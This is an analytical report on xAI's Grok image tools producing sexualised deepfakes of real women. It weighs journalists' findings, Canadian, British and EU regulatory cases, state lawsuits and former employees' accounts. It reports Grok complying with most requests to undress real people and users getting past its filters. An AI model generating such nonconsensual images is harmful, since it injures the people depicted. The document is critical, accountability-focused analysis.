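Researchers told WIRED that the filters xAI had added since January seemed to have reduced the nudification of real people. Fewer such images were appearing on X. People on Reddit and on forums devoted to making deepfakes with Musk's products were also complaining about stricter moderation.

Antipov reported that undressing real people with Grok had become harder and that the restrictions had reduced the problem without ending it. This contradicts both the article's headline, that xAI "didn't even try", and Social Media Today's conclusion that xAI had limited access to its image tools instead of improving its safeguards. The researchers' remarks also contradict both claims.

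The complaints are especially useful evidence because they came from people who had been trying to use the tools and had no reason to flatter xAI. But a few angry threads don't measure how well the filters worked. Some users may have wanted explicit pictures of invented adults, which xAI allows, and been blocked by filters that were too broad. Anyone who had found a way round the filters had good reason to keep quiet about it.

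The fall on X is better established, because the Delft figures from February and March also point to it. Its cause is less certain, because the paywall and the end of the craze may explain part of the fall that the researchers attribute to the filters.

The decline and the June finds can both be real, since they may involve different ways of making an image. xAI can look for uploaded photos and for requests to change someone's clothing, but a user may not need a photo to show a famous woman in an invented scene. If xAI's filters had improved mainly against edits, nudification would fall while deepfakes of celebrities continued. This is a guess, because IBTimes UK does not report how many of WIRED's finds began with an uploaded photo.

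If the guess is right, the improvement mainly protects private individuals, and investigators who could recognise only famous people would have missed most of it.

### Which finds broke a promise

Salvatico writes that xAI failed to keep its earlier promises, and most headlines implied the same. This is hard to show from the January pledge for much of what WIRED found, because X's pledge did not mention Grok.com. The table compares the April and June findings with the pledge and with the companies' rules for users.

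| What the journalists found | The January pledge | Rules for users |
|---|---|---|
| Real women edited into revealing clothes, posted on X (NBC) | Broken if the @Grok account made the edits | Broken if the edit counts as "undressing" |
| Explicit deepfakes of famous women on Grok.com | Not covered | Broken |
| Captivity videos of partly clothed famous women on Grok.com | Not covered | Probably broken |
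| Posts on X leading to nude deepfakes | Arguably broken until X removed them | Broken |
| The bikini video of St. Clair on X | Unclear, since it was not nudity | Broken, according to X |
| Explicit videos of invented women | Not covered | Allowed |

The clearest case against the companies concerns posts on X. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* summarises the pledge as a promise by X to remove all posts containing images of non-consensual nudity. A post that was only a few days old when WIRED found it is weak evidence that X broke this promise. X could also have argued that a post linking to Grok.com does not itself contain the image, but it took the posts down.

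The users who made explicit deepfakes on Grok.com broke xAI's long-standing ban on pornographic likenesses, which they had agreed to follow. It is less clear whether the captivity videos broke that ban, because a partly clothed woman in a giant's fist may not be pornographic in the ordinary sense, however degrading the scene. xAI also prohibited "causing harm or engaging in abusive activity", which is broad enough to cover such a video but too vague for users or moderators to know where the limit is.

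xAI's claim in March that its safeguards blocked explicit, non-consensual deepfakes made no exception for the website. An explicit deepfake that someone made on Grok.com in April or May would contradict this directly. WIRED may have found several, but Grok.com does not show when a user made an image.

The companies have since repeated the claim in softer terms. In the November statement that Harrison Dupré reports, X described Grok Imagine's protections as "designed to refuse any request" for explicit images of real people or of minors. The statement covers the website as well as X, but it probably doesn't cover St. Clair's bikini video, since a bikini is not usually explicit. It also describes only the filters' purpose, and filters designed to refuse such requests can still miss many of them.

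The explicit videos of invented women broke neither the pledge nor the rules. They are evidence of what xAI permits, but counting them with the deepfakes would overstate how far the company had broken its pledge. According to Indicator, adult performers were also asking Grok in January to undress their own pictures to attract attention. A sexualised image of a real person on a public page could therefore be one that she made herself, although that is very unlikely for a congresswoman or a film star.

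### Undated links and no rate

The missing dates are the most serious weakness in WIRED's evidence about Grok's filters. Grok Imagine became available in the summer of 2025, so users could have made any of the images during the ten months or so before WIRED published. Slightly more than half of that period came before the January pledge, and Harrison Dupré's timeline for Futurism cites reports that the website was still making photorealistic nudes of real people the day after the pledge. A page that a user created that week and left up would have looked the same in June as a day-old page.

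The links that users had recently shared on X only slightly narrow down when the images were made, since a post from June shows only that the image existed by then. People usually share a new picture soon after making it, so many of these were probably recent, but the links don't prove it. The summary of Antipov's article mentions "dozens of new violations", but the word "new" is unsupported.

WIRED's numbers don't show what share of Grok's output is sexualised. It reported that "dozens" of the "hundreds" of links led to sexualised material, which could mean anything from under 3% (24 of 900) to 45% (90 of 200). Exact numbers would not help much, because WIRED did not draw the links at random from everything on Grok.com. It could review only links it had found, and links collected from a deepfake forum, for example, would be full of deepfakes even if they made up a tiny fraction of Grok's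 output.

IBTimes UK suggests that the investigation found only a glimpse of what users make in private. This must be true in terms of volume, since most of Grok's output never gets a public link. But private output could still be less sexual overall, because while some users would hide their worst images, many others wouldn't bother to share a harmless edit of a holiday photo.

### Making, hosting and removing

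An image's age matters much less to the charge in WIRED's headline, that Grok was still *hosting* sexualised deepfakes. If a user made a nude picture of a singer in September 2025 and the page still opened in June 2026, xAI was still delivering that picture to anyone with the link. The date would mean that the new filters hadn't failed to block the picture, but it would make the hosting look worse, because xAI had had longer to find the file.

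A filter on image generation has to decide within seconds, usually from a prompt and one finished picture, and users notice at once if it is too strict. A company that stores the files can take longer to check them, and can recheck old material whenever it develops a better classifier. It can also check an image when a user asks for a public link, which would mean examining far fewer pictures than Grok makes in total, and hardly any users would mind a one-minute delay at that point.

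Social Media Today argues that nobody can block every harmful request, because there are endless ways to phrase one. This is a fair point about prompts, but it doesn't excuse what was on the site. A classifier can check a finished picture for nudity and compare the face with those of well-known people, whatever wording produced it. NewsX, in an article on the NBC review, recommends better face recognition when users try to edit photos, and the same technique could be used on stored files. It would do little for private individuals, whose faces wouldn't be in a database of well-known people, and adding them would create a privacy problem.

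X and xAI share the task of removing Grok deepfakes. If X deletes a post, the page on Grok.com can stay up and someone else can post the link. If xAI closes the page, copies that users uploaded directly to X remain. In June the companies acted on both sites, which is what a victim would need. But outsiders can't tell whether a page that no longer opens was deleted or only made private again, with the file still in its creator's account.

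Marsh argues that AI-made sexual images posted without consent are a much wider problem on X than Grok's own output. Anyone can make a deepfake with another tool and upload it, so X could still host such images even if Grok stopped making them. A fall in deepfakes on X therefore doesn't precisely measure how well Grok's filters work, and a deepfake on X doesn't by itself show that those filters have failed. Material on Grok.com is easier to interpret because xAI both made it and stored it.

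None of the news reports mentions any of the women asking xAI to remove an image before WIRED's enquiry, so there is no evidence that xAI broke its promise to act within 48 hours of a valid request.

X and xAI could document from their own records how well removal works. In the spring of 2026, Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, asked X how users can report nude or sexually explicit images made with Grok, how many such reports X and xAI had received in the past year, and what they had done in response (Office of Senator Ossoff, *Letter to X re Nudify Apps*, 2026). To judge the hosting on Grok.com, one would also need to know how long each image had been public before xAI took it down, and how often xAI had found images without being told.

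## What regulators concluded about the safeguards

Journalists and researchers had to judge Grok's safeguards by the images that got past them, but regulators can also ask the companies for internal documents. Ofcom opened a case on 12 January 2026, followed by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada on the 15th and the European Commission on the 26th. On 11 June the Canadian Commissioner found that X Corp. and xAI had both broken the law, but did not consider the matter resolved. The British and European investigations were still under way in early December.

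### The Canadian investigation

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada told the companies about its investigation on 14 January, a day before the public announcement, and noted that X had since said it would address the matter. X may therefore have known about the Canadian case when it posted the January pledge. But Ofcom and California had also opened investigations by then, so it is impossible to tell which investigation, if any, prompted the post.

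X Corp. and xAI are American, but Canada's privacy law for businesses, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), applies to foreign companies with a "real and substantial connection" to the country. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that both companies have one. Both earn money from users in Canada, where xAI had about 1.3 million users a day in February 2026. X Corp. can also collect and use information about Canadians who have never used X or Grok, such as a woman whose photo somebody else uploads.

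The Commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, relied on the companies' written answers and on public information, including the outside counts of Grok's images. His report describes no tests of Grok by his Office's staff. It is therefore a good guide to what the companies had prepared and how they responded, but it contains no new measurement of what Grok was still producing.

### Consent, and whose job it was to get it

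PIPEDA requires a business to have a person's knowledge and consent before it collects, uses or discloses personal information about them. The body in a nudified photo is partly invented, so the Commissioner first had to decide whether such a picture is personal information, which PIPEDA defines as "information about an identifiable individual". The Commissioner held that a deepfake meets this definition because it appears to be about a particular person, even when what it shows is false. Otherwise, people would have less protection as more of the picture was made up.

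The Office's guidelines generally require a business to get express consent if the information is sensitive, if the person would not reasonably expect this use of it, or if the use creates a real risk of significant harm. The Commissioner found all three, though any one would have been enough. People who post a holiday photo do not expect a stranger to turn it into a sexual image, and somebody else may have posted the photo. The possible harms included damage to reputation, blackmail and lost work.

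Neither X Corp. nor xAI had any process for obtaining consent. They told the Commissioner that getting consent was not their job, because users "bear primary responsibility for the content that they generate". X Corp. argued that a user who tags the @Grok account initiates and determines any use of personal information. xAI made the same argument about whoever types the prompt. Both also argued that users make these images for "personal" and "artistic" purposes, and that PIPEDA therefore did not oblige the companies to get consent.

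This argument has some merit, because the user picks the victim, supplies the photo and decides what to ask for. Nobody expects the maker of ordinary photo-editing software to contact everyone whose picture a customer retouches. But that software can run on the customer's own computer, whereas Grok's image tools run as an online service. The Commissioner pointed to the companies' privacy policies. xAI states in its policy that it collects users' prompts and images, along with Grok's output, to provide its service, and X Corp. states in its policy that it collects posts for similar reasons. The companies built the tool, host it and offer it as part of a business, so their reasons are commercial even if a user's are personal.

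The Commissioner concluded that X Corp. and xAI had both broken the law by failing to ensure that the people depicted had given valid consent. This undercuts xAI's terms, which have the person uploading a photo guarantee that they hold all the necessary permissions. A man who wants to make a sexualised image of a colleague can give that guarantee without having her or his consent.

Samra, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, reads the decision as a warning that AI developers may remain accountable when their systems enable harmful or foreseeable misuse of personal information. That seems right, and the reasoning could apply well beyond Grok, since most popular image generators also run on their makers' servers. But the companies rejected the Commissioner's conclusions, and a court might divide responsibility differently.

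### Whether the purpose was appropriate

Under PIPEDA, a business's purpose in handling someone's personal information must also be one that a reasonable person would find appropriate in the circumstances. The Commissioner applied four factors that Canada's Federal Court set out in *Turner v. Telus Communications*: how sensitive the information is, whether the business has a genuine need, whether it could achieve the same ends with less intrusion, and whether the loss of privacy is proportionate to the benefits.

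The companies said they had never intended Grok to make sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people. The Commissioner accepted that they had a genuine business interest in offering an image tool, but not in offering one that allows such deepfakes without consent. This is a sensible way to treat intention, because a company that knows its product can do serious damage remains responsible even if it says it intended something else.

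On the third factor, the Commissioner found that the companies could have built a less intrusive tool "at a comparable cost and with comparable benefits" by adding strong safeguards before launch. This is the least developed part of the reasoning. The Commissioner does not estimate the cost, and a stricter filter would also make the tool less useful to users by refusing more harmless requests. But the cost is unlikely to have been prohibitive, since ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama all refused the prompts that Reuters tried on them in January.

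The assessment of proportionality depended largely on consent. The Commissioner conceded that checking the consent of everyone depicted may be difficult or even impractical on a general social network or an open chatbot. The Office had previously held that websites carrying pornographic images and videos need rigorous measures to ensure that everyone shown has consented. It did not accept the difficulty as an excuse for X Corp. and xAI, because their own choices about how to build and release the tool had created the problem. If they could not check consent, they had to stop Grok from generating the images.

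In practice, the Commissioner's standard leaves little room for consensual sexualised deepfakes. A performer who wants Grok to undress her own photo cannot prove to xAI that she is the woman in it, so a filter that meets the standard would probably have to refuse her too. xAI could build a system to verify consent, but the companies did not tell the Commissioner that they planned one.

The Commissioner's reasoning also counters xAI's defence in the Dutch case that it could not stop all abuse. According to the Commissioner, the companies "cannot claim that it would be impossible to limit the harms" of a tool they made and released. Limiting harm is a lower standard than stopping all abuse, and by the Commissioner's account the companies had not met it when the crisis began.

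### The risk assessments and the ten-day delay

The companies cited their privacy impact assessments to show that they had taken care, but gaps in the assessments counted against them. The Commissioner rejected xAI's reason for not assessing the @Grok account separately, holding that the account affected privacy differently even though the data was processed in the same way.

In its updated assessment of March 2026, X Corp. praised its incident response protocol without saying what it involves. The company also said it had carried out a security assessment when it built Grok into X. But a security assessment may look for different things from a privacy assessment, and X Corp. could have passed one even if Grok, working as designed, digitally undressed people.

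The Commissioner also faulted the companies' response. They began their crisis protocol on 28 December but took more than ten days to introduce the technical measures they described. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate of three million sexualised images covers almost exactly that period, 29 December to 8 January, so nearly all of those images appeared after the companies knew they had a problem. By that estimate, the account posted an average of about 270,000 a day. Blocking edits of people's photos on 29 December would have prevented far more harm than the same block did on 8 January.

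X Corp. told the Commissioner that it had also suspended users who broke its rules repeatedly or egregiously, and had reported some of them to the police. The published findings give no numbers for these actions, so it is unclear how many people faced the "consequences" that X had threatened on 3 January.

### Why the case stayed open

By June the companies had added several layers of safeguards, which the Commissioner called encouraging. The Commissioner still found the complaint "well-founded" and not resolved, because the companies had not shown that the safeguards worked. They had provided no results for standalone Grok, and for X they had provided only the claim of a fall by half. They mostly described what the newest measures would do. They said that the safeguards "will improve xAI's ability to detect and address" misuse, and that the company "aims to improve" prevention over time.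 The Commissioner quoted this language with emphasis added.

This finding concerns a lack of proof, so the safeguards may still have worked fairly well by June. BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* reports that Dufresne went further than the written conclusion at a news conference on 11 June, saying that xAI was still violating the law. The two statements can be reconciled, because the companies still had no way of obtaining consent and every sexualised deepfake that got through would break the consent rule again. The Commissioner did not know how many were getting through in June.

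Dufresne made five recommendations.

| Recommendation | Deadline | The companies' answer |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend Grok Imagine on all products until the companies show that their safeguards can prevent sexualised deepfakes | Immediately | Refused |
| Set up a formal process for foreseeing and reducing other privacy problems in image tools and new products | Six months | Accepted, though they said they already had such processes |
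| Give the Office an independent audit of the safeguards on all three ways of reaching Grok, with statistics | Every year until the problem is fully resolved | Accepted |
| Document that they look for sexualised deepfakes regularly, and not only after an incident | Six months | Accepted |
| Report progress on warnings to users, and on audits and assessments before release | Three months | Accepted |

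### The refusal to suspend Grok Imagine

The companies argued that their new safeguards and searches made a suspension unwarranted. insauga's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* quotes Dufresne's reasons for requesting one: "press pause, fix the issue given the harms". Dufresne added that a pause gives a company an incentive to fix things quickly. A pause would also have given xAI a strong reason to measure how well its filters worked, since good results would have brought the product back.

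The recommended suspension would also have stopped people from using Grok Imagine to make landscapes, logos and cartoons. A ban on editing photos of people would have dealt with most nudification and affected other users much less, although Grok could still have made deepfakes of celebrities from their names. The published recommendations do not include such a ban, and there is no sign in the companies' reported answers that they offered one.

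"They've not accepted to do this, and I can't force them to do it," Dufresne said, according to BetaKit. The Office can neither fine a company nor order it to suspend a product. To compel one, it would have to go to court, which he called "lengthy" and "expensive". Indonesia and Malaysia, by contrast, had cut off access to Grok within days in January, before any regulator had completed an investigation.

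The lack of powers makes the companies' cooperation harder to interpret. Dufresne described "good collaboration" with xAI, and the companies accepted four of the five recommendations. They refused the only one that would have interrupted the product. The other four require processes, documents and reports, which impose some burden but do not oblige xAI to block any images.

### What the companies agreed to report

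The undertakings could still be valuable because they would produce the evidence that has been missing since January. The companies promised the Commissioner quarterly reports with "corroborating evidence (including statistics and metrics)". The reports are to cover what they have done to improve their safeguards, how well they review and remove forbidden material and handle complaints, and their progress on the other recommendations. A qualified third party must carry out the annual audit, which must cover the two versions of Grok on X and standalone Grok, whose private output outsiders cannot count.

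The published recommendations call for figures on effectiveness but don't specify which ones, so the companies could report how many requests their filters blocked and leave out how many got through. An auditor would learn more by running the same set of forbidden requests on all three versions every few months.

*Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026) states that the reports will continue until the issue is "fully resolved", a phrase the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada does not define. No filter can guarantee that Grok will never make another sexualised deepfake, so the Office will eventually have to decide how rare they must be for the issue to count as resolved.

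If the deadlines ran from 11 June, the progress update and the first quarterly report were both due around 11 September, and the two six-month deadlines fall in mid-December. Neither the Office nor the companies appear to have published any report or audit by early December. The companies promised to send the material to the Office, not to publish it, so the lack of publication is not evidence that they broke the undertaking. The public still has no better measure of the safeguards than it had in June.

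Dufresne also used the case to argue for a stronger privacy law, with binding orders, financial penalties and a legal duty to assess privacy risks before high-risk activities (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada on investigation into Grok chatbot*, 2026). The day before the statement, the government had introduced a bill on social media and chatbots. According to BetaKit, it would create a Canadian Digital Safety Commission able to fine companies and give them orders. These proposals did not add to what the Office could require of xAI in June.

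### Ofcom's case against X

Ofcom is investigating X Internet Unlimited Company, the legal provider of X, under the UK's Online Safety Act (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties*, 2026). The Act requires X to assess the risk of illegal content on its service and to take proportionate measures to keep people from encountering the most serious kinds, which include intimate image abuse and CSAM. X must also minimise how long such material stays up and remove it swiftly once the company knows about it.

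These duties concern a company's systems, so neither one deepfake on X nor a fall in the number of deepfakes would settle whether the company had complied. Ofcom has to establish what X knew about the risk and what it did about it. The duty to assess illegal content took effect on 16 March 2025, about a month before the @Grok account gained the ability to edit photos, the feature behind the crisis.

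Ofcom sent X legally binding requests for information the week after it opened the case. If it has reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it will issue a provisional notice, and X will respond before Ofcom makes a final decision. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to order payment firms or advertisers to withdraw from a service, or internet providers to block it. Ofcom (2026) warned in a February update that the law sets a high bar for blocking and that it does not expect to seek it routinely.

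### Why standalone Grok falls outside

That update also explained why Ofcom was not investigating xAI. The Online Safety Act regulates services on which users share material with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. A chatbot falls outside the Act if people can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search several websites or databases to answer them, and it can't generate pornography. Standalone Grok can produce nudity, so it may not meet the last condition. But even when the Act covers a chatbot, it can leave most of the chatbot's output uncovered. According to Ofcom, an image that a chatbot makes without searching the internet is generally covered only if it is pornographic or if users can share it with other users of the chatbot.

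If the material is pornographic, the provider must use effective age checks to keep children from seeing it. Even perfect age checks would not stop adults from making fake nude images of their colleagues. In February Ofcom was considering whether to investigate xAI under the age-check rule, but said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by standalone Grok "in this case".

Ofcom's case therefore covers a picture made with Grok only if it appears on X. When a user tags the @Grok account, the picture appears on X and X's duties apply. They don't apply to a picture made in the standalone app unless the user posts it on X. The Guardian's January test is only partly useful to Ofcom because the reporters made their videos on standalone Grok, which the case does not cover, and then posted them on X, which it does.

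The Act arguably covers xAI's hosting of publicly linked pages on Grok.com, because anyone with the link can open them, which looks much like sharing between users. Ofcom did not discuss these links in February, four months before WIRED showed what some of them contained. Its reason for not pursuing xAI was about creating images rather than hosting them.

British criminal law goes further than Ofcom's powers, but it is aimed mainly at the people who make and share the pictures. Sharing an intimate image without consent was already an offence in January, and Ofcom noted that creating or requesting one would become an offence on 6 February. X announced its UK geoblock on 14 January, three weeks before that change took effect, which complicates the common explanation that X was complying with a law against creating such images.

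Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), can act against xAI more easily than Ofcom can. It opened an investigation of both companies on 3 February. Ofcom says the ICO is examining how they developed and deployed Grok, whether they processed personal data lawfully and fairly, and whether they had suitable safeguards against harmful manipulated images. Dufresne answered similar questions in June. Unlike Ofcom, the ICO does not have to show that anyone shared the image.

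### The October update

On 14 October Ofcom narrowed its case to illegal content. It had found that, under specific conditions, accounts that had not proved their age could still open adults-only pornographic material on X. X fixed this at once, and Ofcom set aside its questions about the duties to protect children from harmful content. It made no findings on whether X had breached those duties and said it might return to them if new information emerged.

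The fault had little to do with Grok, and Ofcom described it as not directly related to the reports that had led to the investigation. X's quick fix is therefore no evidence that Grok's image filters had improved, though it shows that X can change a safeguard promptly when a regulator that can fine it points to a specific defect.

The remaining case is more relevant to the women whose photos Grok altered, because it covers intimate image abuse as well as CSAM. Ofcom also set aside the duties on reporting and complaints, but only for content harmful to children, which implies that it is still examining how X handles complaints about illegal content. If so, Ofcom could eventually establish how many people in Britain asked X to remove a Grok image and how long they waited, which nobody outside the company now knows.

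Ofcom's case may not cover a large share of the winter's pictures. Ofcom described the material as content that "may amount to" intimate image abuse, and it has not said whether that includes bikini edits. In October it was aiming to publish another update before the end of the year. The case was still open on 2 December, nearly eleven months after it began, and Ofcom had issued no provisional notice.

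### The European Commission's case

European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier called Grok's output illegal on 5 January, but the Commission only opened a formal case three weeks later. The case falls under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large online platforms to identify and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists three such risks: the spread of illegal content, harm in relation to gender-based violence, and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. It adds that these risks "seem to have materialised", which is stronger language than usual for opening a case but is not a finding that X broke the law.

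X also had to send the Commission a special risk assessment before it deployed any Grok feature that would critically change the platform's risks. This could be the easiest part of the case to prove, because it depends on whether X sent the assessment before the launch, not on whether a filter was good enough, which can be argued over for years. X could still argue that Grok's image tools were not a critical change, but that would be hard to defend after the events of that winter.

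*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk. This suggests that X had not thought of Grok as part of its duties under the DSA, although it could have covered Grok in a separate assessment. Vergnolle argues that those duties do cover Grok, because it is either part of X's service or a system related to it.

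One of the reports describes CSAM as a "highly adversarial area" but rates its spread on X as a "low risk item". xAI's privacy assessment in the Canadian case gave periodic sexualised deepfakes the same rating. In both cases the companies seem to have assumed, when rating the risk, that their existing controls worked, although a risk assessment should test that assumption.

Vergnolle calls the case a test of whether the EU can enforce the DSA even "where the content's illegality is least in doubt", which overstates how clearly illegal the images were. Vergnolle treats the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate of more than 23,000 images as a count of CSAM, but the Center counted sexualised images of people who appeared to be children, under a definition that included swimwear. Some of these were certainly illegal, but others may not have been. It is even less clear that the adult bikini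 pictures, which made up most of the craze, were illegal.

The Commission's case concerns Grok's features within X, so it probably doesn't cover standalone Grok, which Ofcom's case also excludes. The "Edit Image" button may be an exception, because it appeared on pictures in X but sent users to Grok.com to make the edit. It would be odd if X were not responsible for a button on its own site just because the editing happened on its sister company's site.

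The Commission can order interim measures if X does not make "meaningful adjustments", accept binding commitments from the company, or decide that it has broken the law, according to a copy of the Commission's press release on the South African site IT-Online. Now that the Commission has opened its case, national regulators can no longer enforce the DSA against X over the same suspected infringements. The Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, is associated with the investigation because X has its EU base in Ireland.

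On 3 December, more than ten months after the case opened, Vergnolle described it as still pending. The Commission does not appear to have published even preliminary findings on Grok. Vergnolle notes that European regulators are under intense pressure from the US administration to scale back DSA enforcement, though there is no direct evidence that the pressure has slowed the Grok case.

### The EU's new ban on nudification tools

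While that case continued, the EU banned nudification tools. The ban took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Kitson explains in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) that a provider may not put an AI system on the EU market unless it has adequate technical safeguards against creating NCII and CSAM, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection. The duty falls on the system's provider, so it should apply to xAI and to standalone Grok, which the DSA and Ofcom cases mostly do not cover.

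The ban may not cover everything users did with Grok that winter. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) says it applies to images of an identifiable person's intimate body parts, or sexually explicit acts, made without that person's consent. An image of a woman in an opaque bikini shows neither. Much of what the Delft researchers found in February and March, where users had asked for more revealing clothes, could also fall outside the ban, depending on how strictly the authorities read it. X's January pledge went further than the new law on this point.

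Authorities are also likely to struggle to judge whether safeguards are "adequate", as the Canadian Commissioner did. xAI can list its filters, as it did for Dufresne, but an authority will also need to know how often they fail. Some countries may not yet have an authority that can ask for that information. The Brussels Times reports that 81 members of the European Parliament warned in late November that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban.

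## Insider accounts and lawsuits on who is to blame

xAI, X and their critics agree that people used Grok to make images it should have refused, but they disagree about why it happened. The companies blame users who broke the rules and worked around the safeguards. Critics, including two American states, say xAI kept the safeguards weak because it wanted more users. No court appears to have ruled on either explanation yet.

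### The companies' case against users

The companies gave their fullest account on 23 November 2026, the day Oregon and Virginia sued. In a statement that Silverman reproduces, the company, by then called SpaceXSI, said that people who tried to make such material with Grok Imagine broke its terms on purpose and were "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It added that its classifiers screen every prompt before Grok makes an image and check every output.

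If both checks were running during the crisis, every forbidden picture that reached a user had passed both. Clever wording may explain how a request got past the first check, but not how a nude picture got past the second. The second check could have misclassified a real woman as an invented adult, but that error could let a nude picture through only because xAI chose to permit nudity at all.

xAI had already taken the argument to court. On 14 July it sued a Grok user in a federal court in Texas, according to Brittain (2026), in *Musk’s xAI sues Grok user over sexualized ‘deepfakes’*. Police had arrested the man earlier in the year on charges of sexually exploiting minors. xAI alleges that he uploaded ordinary photos of adults and children and tried to turn them into explicit deepfakes, in breach of its terms of service. It wants damages and an order permanently barring him from Grok. Stanciuc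 (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, notes that xAI was defending itself at the time against people arguing the opposite.

In the Dutch case in March, the companies' lawyers "categorically" rejected any suggestion that Grok permitted the creation of NCII or CSAM. Four months later, xAI alleged in the suit that a user had misused Grok to create CSAM and had also made non-consensual sexual images of adults. The two positions are compatible only if "permitted" refers to xAI's rules and not to what Grok would do.

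xAI also used the complaint to show that it enforces its rules. It said that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent NCMEC 73,604 reports, which had led to at least 244 arrests. That is about one arrest for every 300 reports, though investigations take time. The number of reports is puzzling, because in April xAI had told Senator Grassley that it made more than 127,000 in the first sixteen weeks of the year. The April total may include reports that xAI sent twice, or the company may have counted differently in July. Neither figure reveals much about how xAI treats people who undress adult women, since NCMEC's reporting system is for child exploitation.

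A contract claim also depends on the user having agreed to the contract. In August a federal judge in San José ruled in a separate privacy case that neither Grok's sign-up page nor its chat screen had given the plaintiff clear enough notice of xAI's terms, according to PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid* (2026). The ruling could help a user whom xAI sues for breaking its terms, if he signed up in the same way, though making CSAM is a crime whatever the terms say.

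### What former employees described

The most detailed evidence for the critics' explanation comes from *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin published in about February 2026. They drew on internal documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. They describe a push from the spring of 2025 to make Grok more popular, in which Musk promoted a new success measure called "user active seconds" and xAI embraced sexual material. Some of their findings are much better supported than others.

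| What the Post reported | Evidence given |
|---|---|
| xAI asked staff to accept exposure to sexual and disturbing material | A copy of the waiver; two former employees |
| xAI wanted recruiters to ask candidates if they were comfortable with explicit material | A human resources note |
| Grok's companion characters had instructions to hold users' attention with emotion and sex | Source code from Grok.com |
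| X's safety teams repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities | Two people |
| xAI's AI safety team had two or three members for most of 2025 | Two people |
| xAI stopped telling staff to skip sexual material when reviewing Grok's output | Three people on the old rule, two on the change |
| Grok complied with about 90% of requests to "undress" someone | One person's estimate |

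The waiver is the best documented item, but it doesn't show whether xAI meant to allow sexual images or block them, since blocking them also requires people to look at them. Staff accounts of training Grok on explicit conversations make it more likely that xAI meant to allow them. The companion instructions are clearer evidence that xAI used sex to keep people chatting, but they concern fictional characters and don't show that xAI wanted users to undress real people in images.

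The warnings matter more, because they bear on what managers knew. Siddiqui and colleagues report in the Post that safety staff gave these warnings "in meetings and messages", so written records may exist. The article does not quote any of the warnings.

If the 90% estimate is right, it would undermine the companies' explanation the most. It comes from someone who worked with the image generator and often saw "undress" requests from the spring of 2025 onwards. At that rate, most users would not have needed to circumvent anything, and the December craze would only have publicised something Grok had been doing for months. But the estimate is one person's impression of the requests they happened to see, and it is unclear from the article how many of the people in the pictures were real. There was also a public warning in June 2025, when a post on X about Grok undressing real women got more than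 27 million views.

The AI safety team's job was to prevent major harms such as users building cyberweapons, so its size is weaker evidence than it looks. A small group of senior staff was responsible for product safety, AI safety and the model's behaviour. Three of them announced in early December that they were leaving. The Post does not give their reasons.

Some of this looks more like disorganisation than strategy. Two people said X's safety teams had trouble working out which xAI team to contact with concerns. With one company running the network and another building the image tool, a known danger could go unaddressed without anyone deciding to accept it. The companies would still be at fault, but not for deliberately weakening the safeguards for profit.

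Grok's average daily downloads were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January, during the scandal, than in the same period of December, according to Sensor Tower figures cited by the Post. The increase does not prove that anyone planned it, but it gave xAI a reason not to hurry. Musk, xAI and X did not answer the Post's detailed questions.

### What Oregon and Virginia allege

The two attorneys general, both Democrats, filed separate but coordinated complaints under consumer-protection law. In the table, Oregon's claims come from Silverman, Virginia's from OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026), and the shared remedies from The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026).

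| | Oregon | Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Multnomah County Circuit Court | State court in Richmond |
| Safety claims the state disputes | X's "zero tolerance" of child sexual exploitation; xAI's policies against it | That the companies had put safeguards in place and enforced them; X's January statements about editing real people |
| Legal duty | Unlawful Trade Practices Act: no misrepresenting safety features, hiding known risks or "unconscionable" practices | Virginia Consumer Protection Act: no misrepresenting safeguards to consumers |
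| Remedy sought | Injunction, civil penalties, legal costs, return of illegal profits | The same, with penalties of $2,500 for each wilful violation |

To win their deception claims, the states have to show that the companies misled consumers about how safe the product was, but not that xAI wanted Grok to undress people. This makes the cases easier to prove, but it changes who counts as the victim. *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (Duncan, 2026), the announcement from Oregon's justice department, includes a statement that Virginia's suit seeks justice for "the millions of Virginians who maintain accounts on X". A woman who has never used X, but whose photo somebody uploaded, is not obviously one of those consumers.

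Virginia calls X's January statements "false, deceptive or misleading", partly because people could still make the images through the standalone app and website. The Delft study would be better evidence, because the ban on edits covered only the @Grok account, and the study recorded that account making revealing edits in February and March, after X had announced measures to prevent them. Siddiqui and colleagues report that xAI was also to apply X's geoblock in the Grok app, a promise missing from many reports of the January pledge. They found that Americans could still make such images in the app afterwards, but a geoblock that applies only where the images are illegal may not have covered those users.

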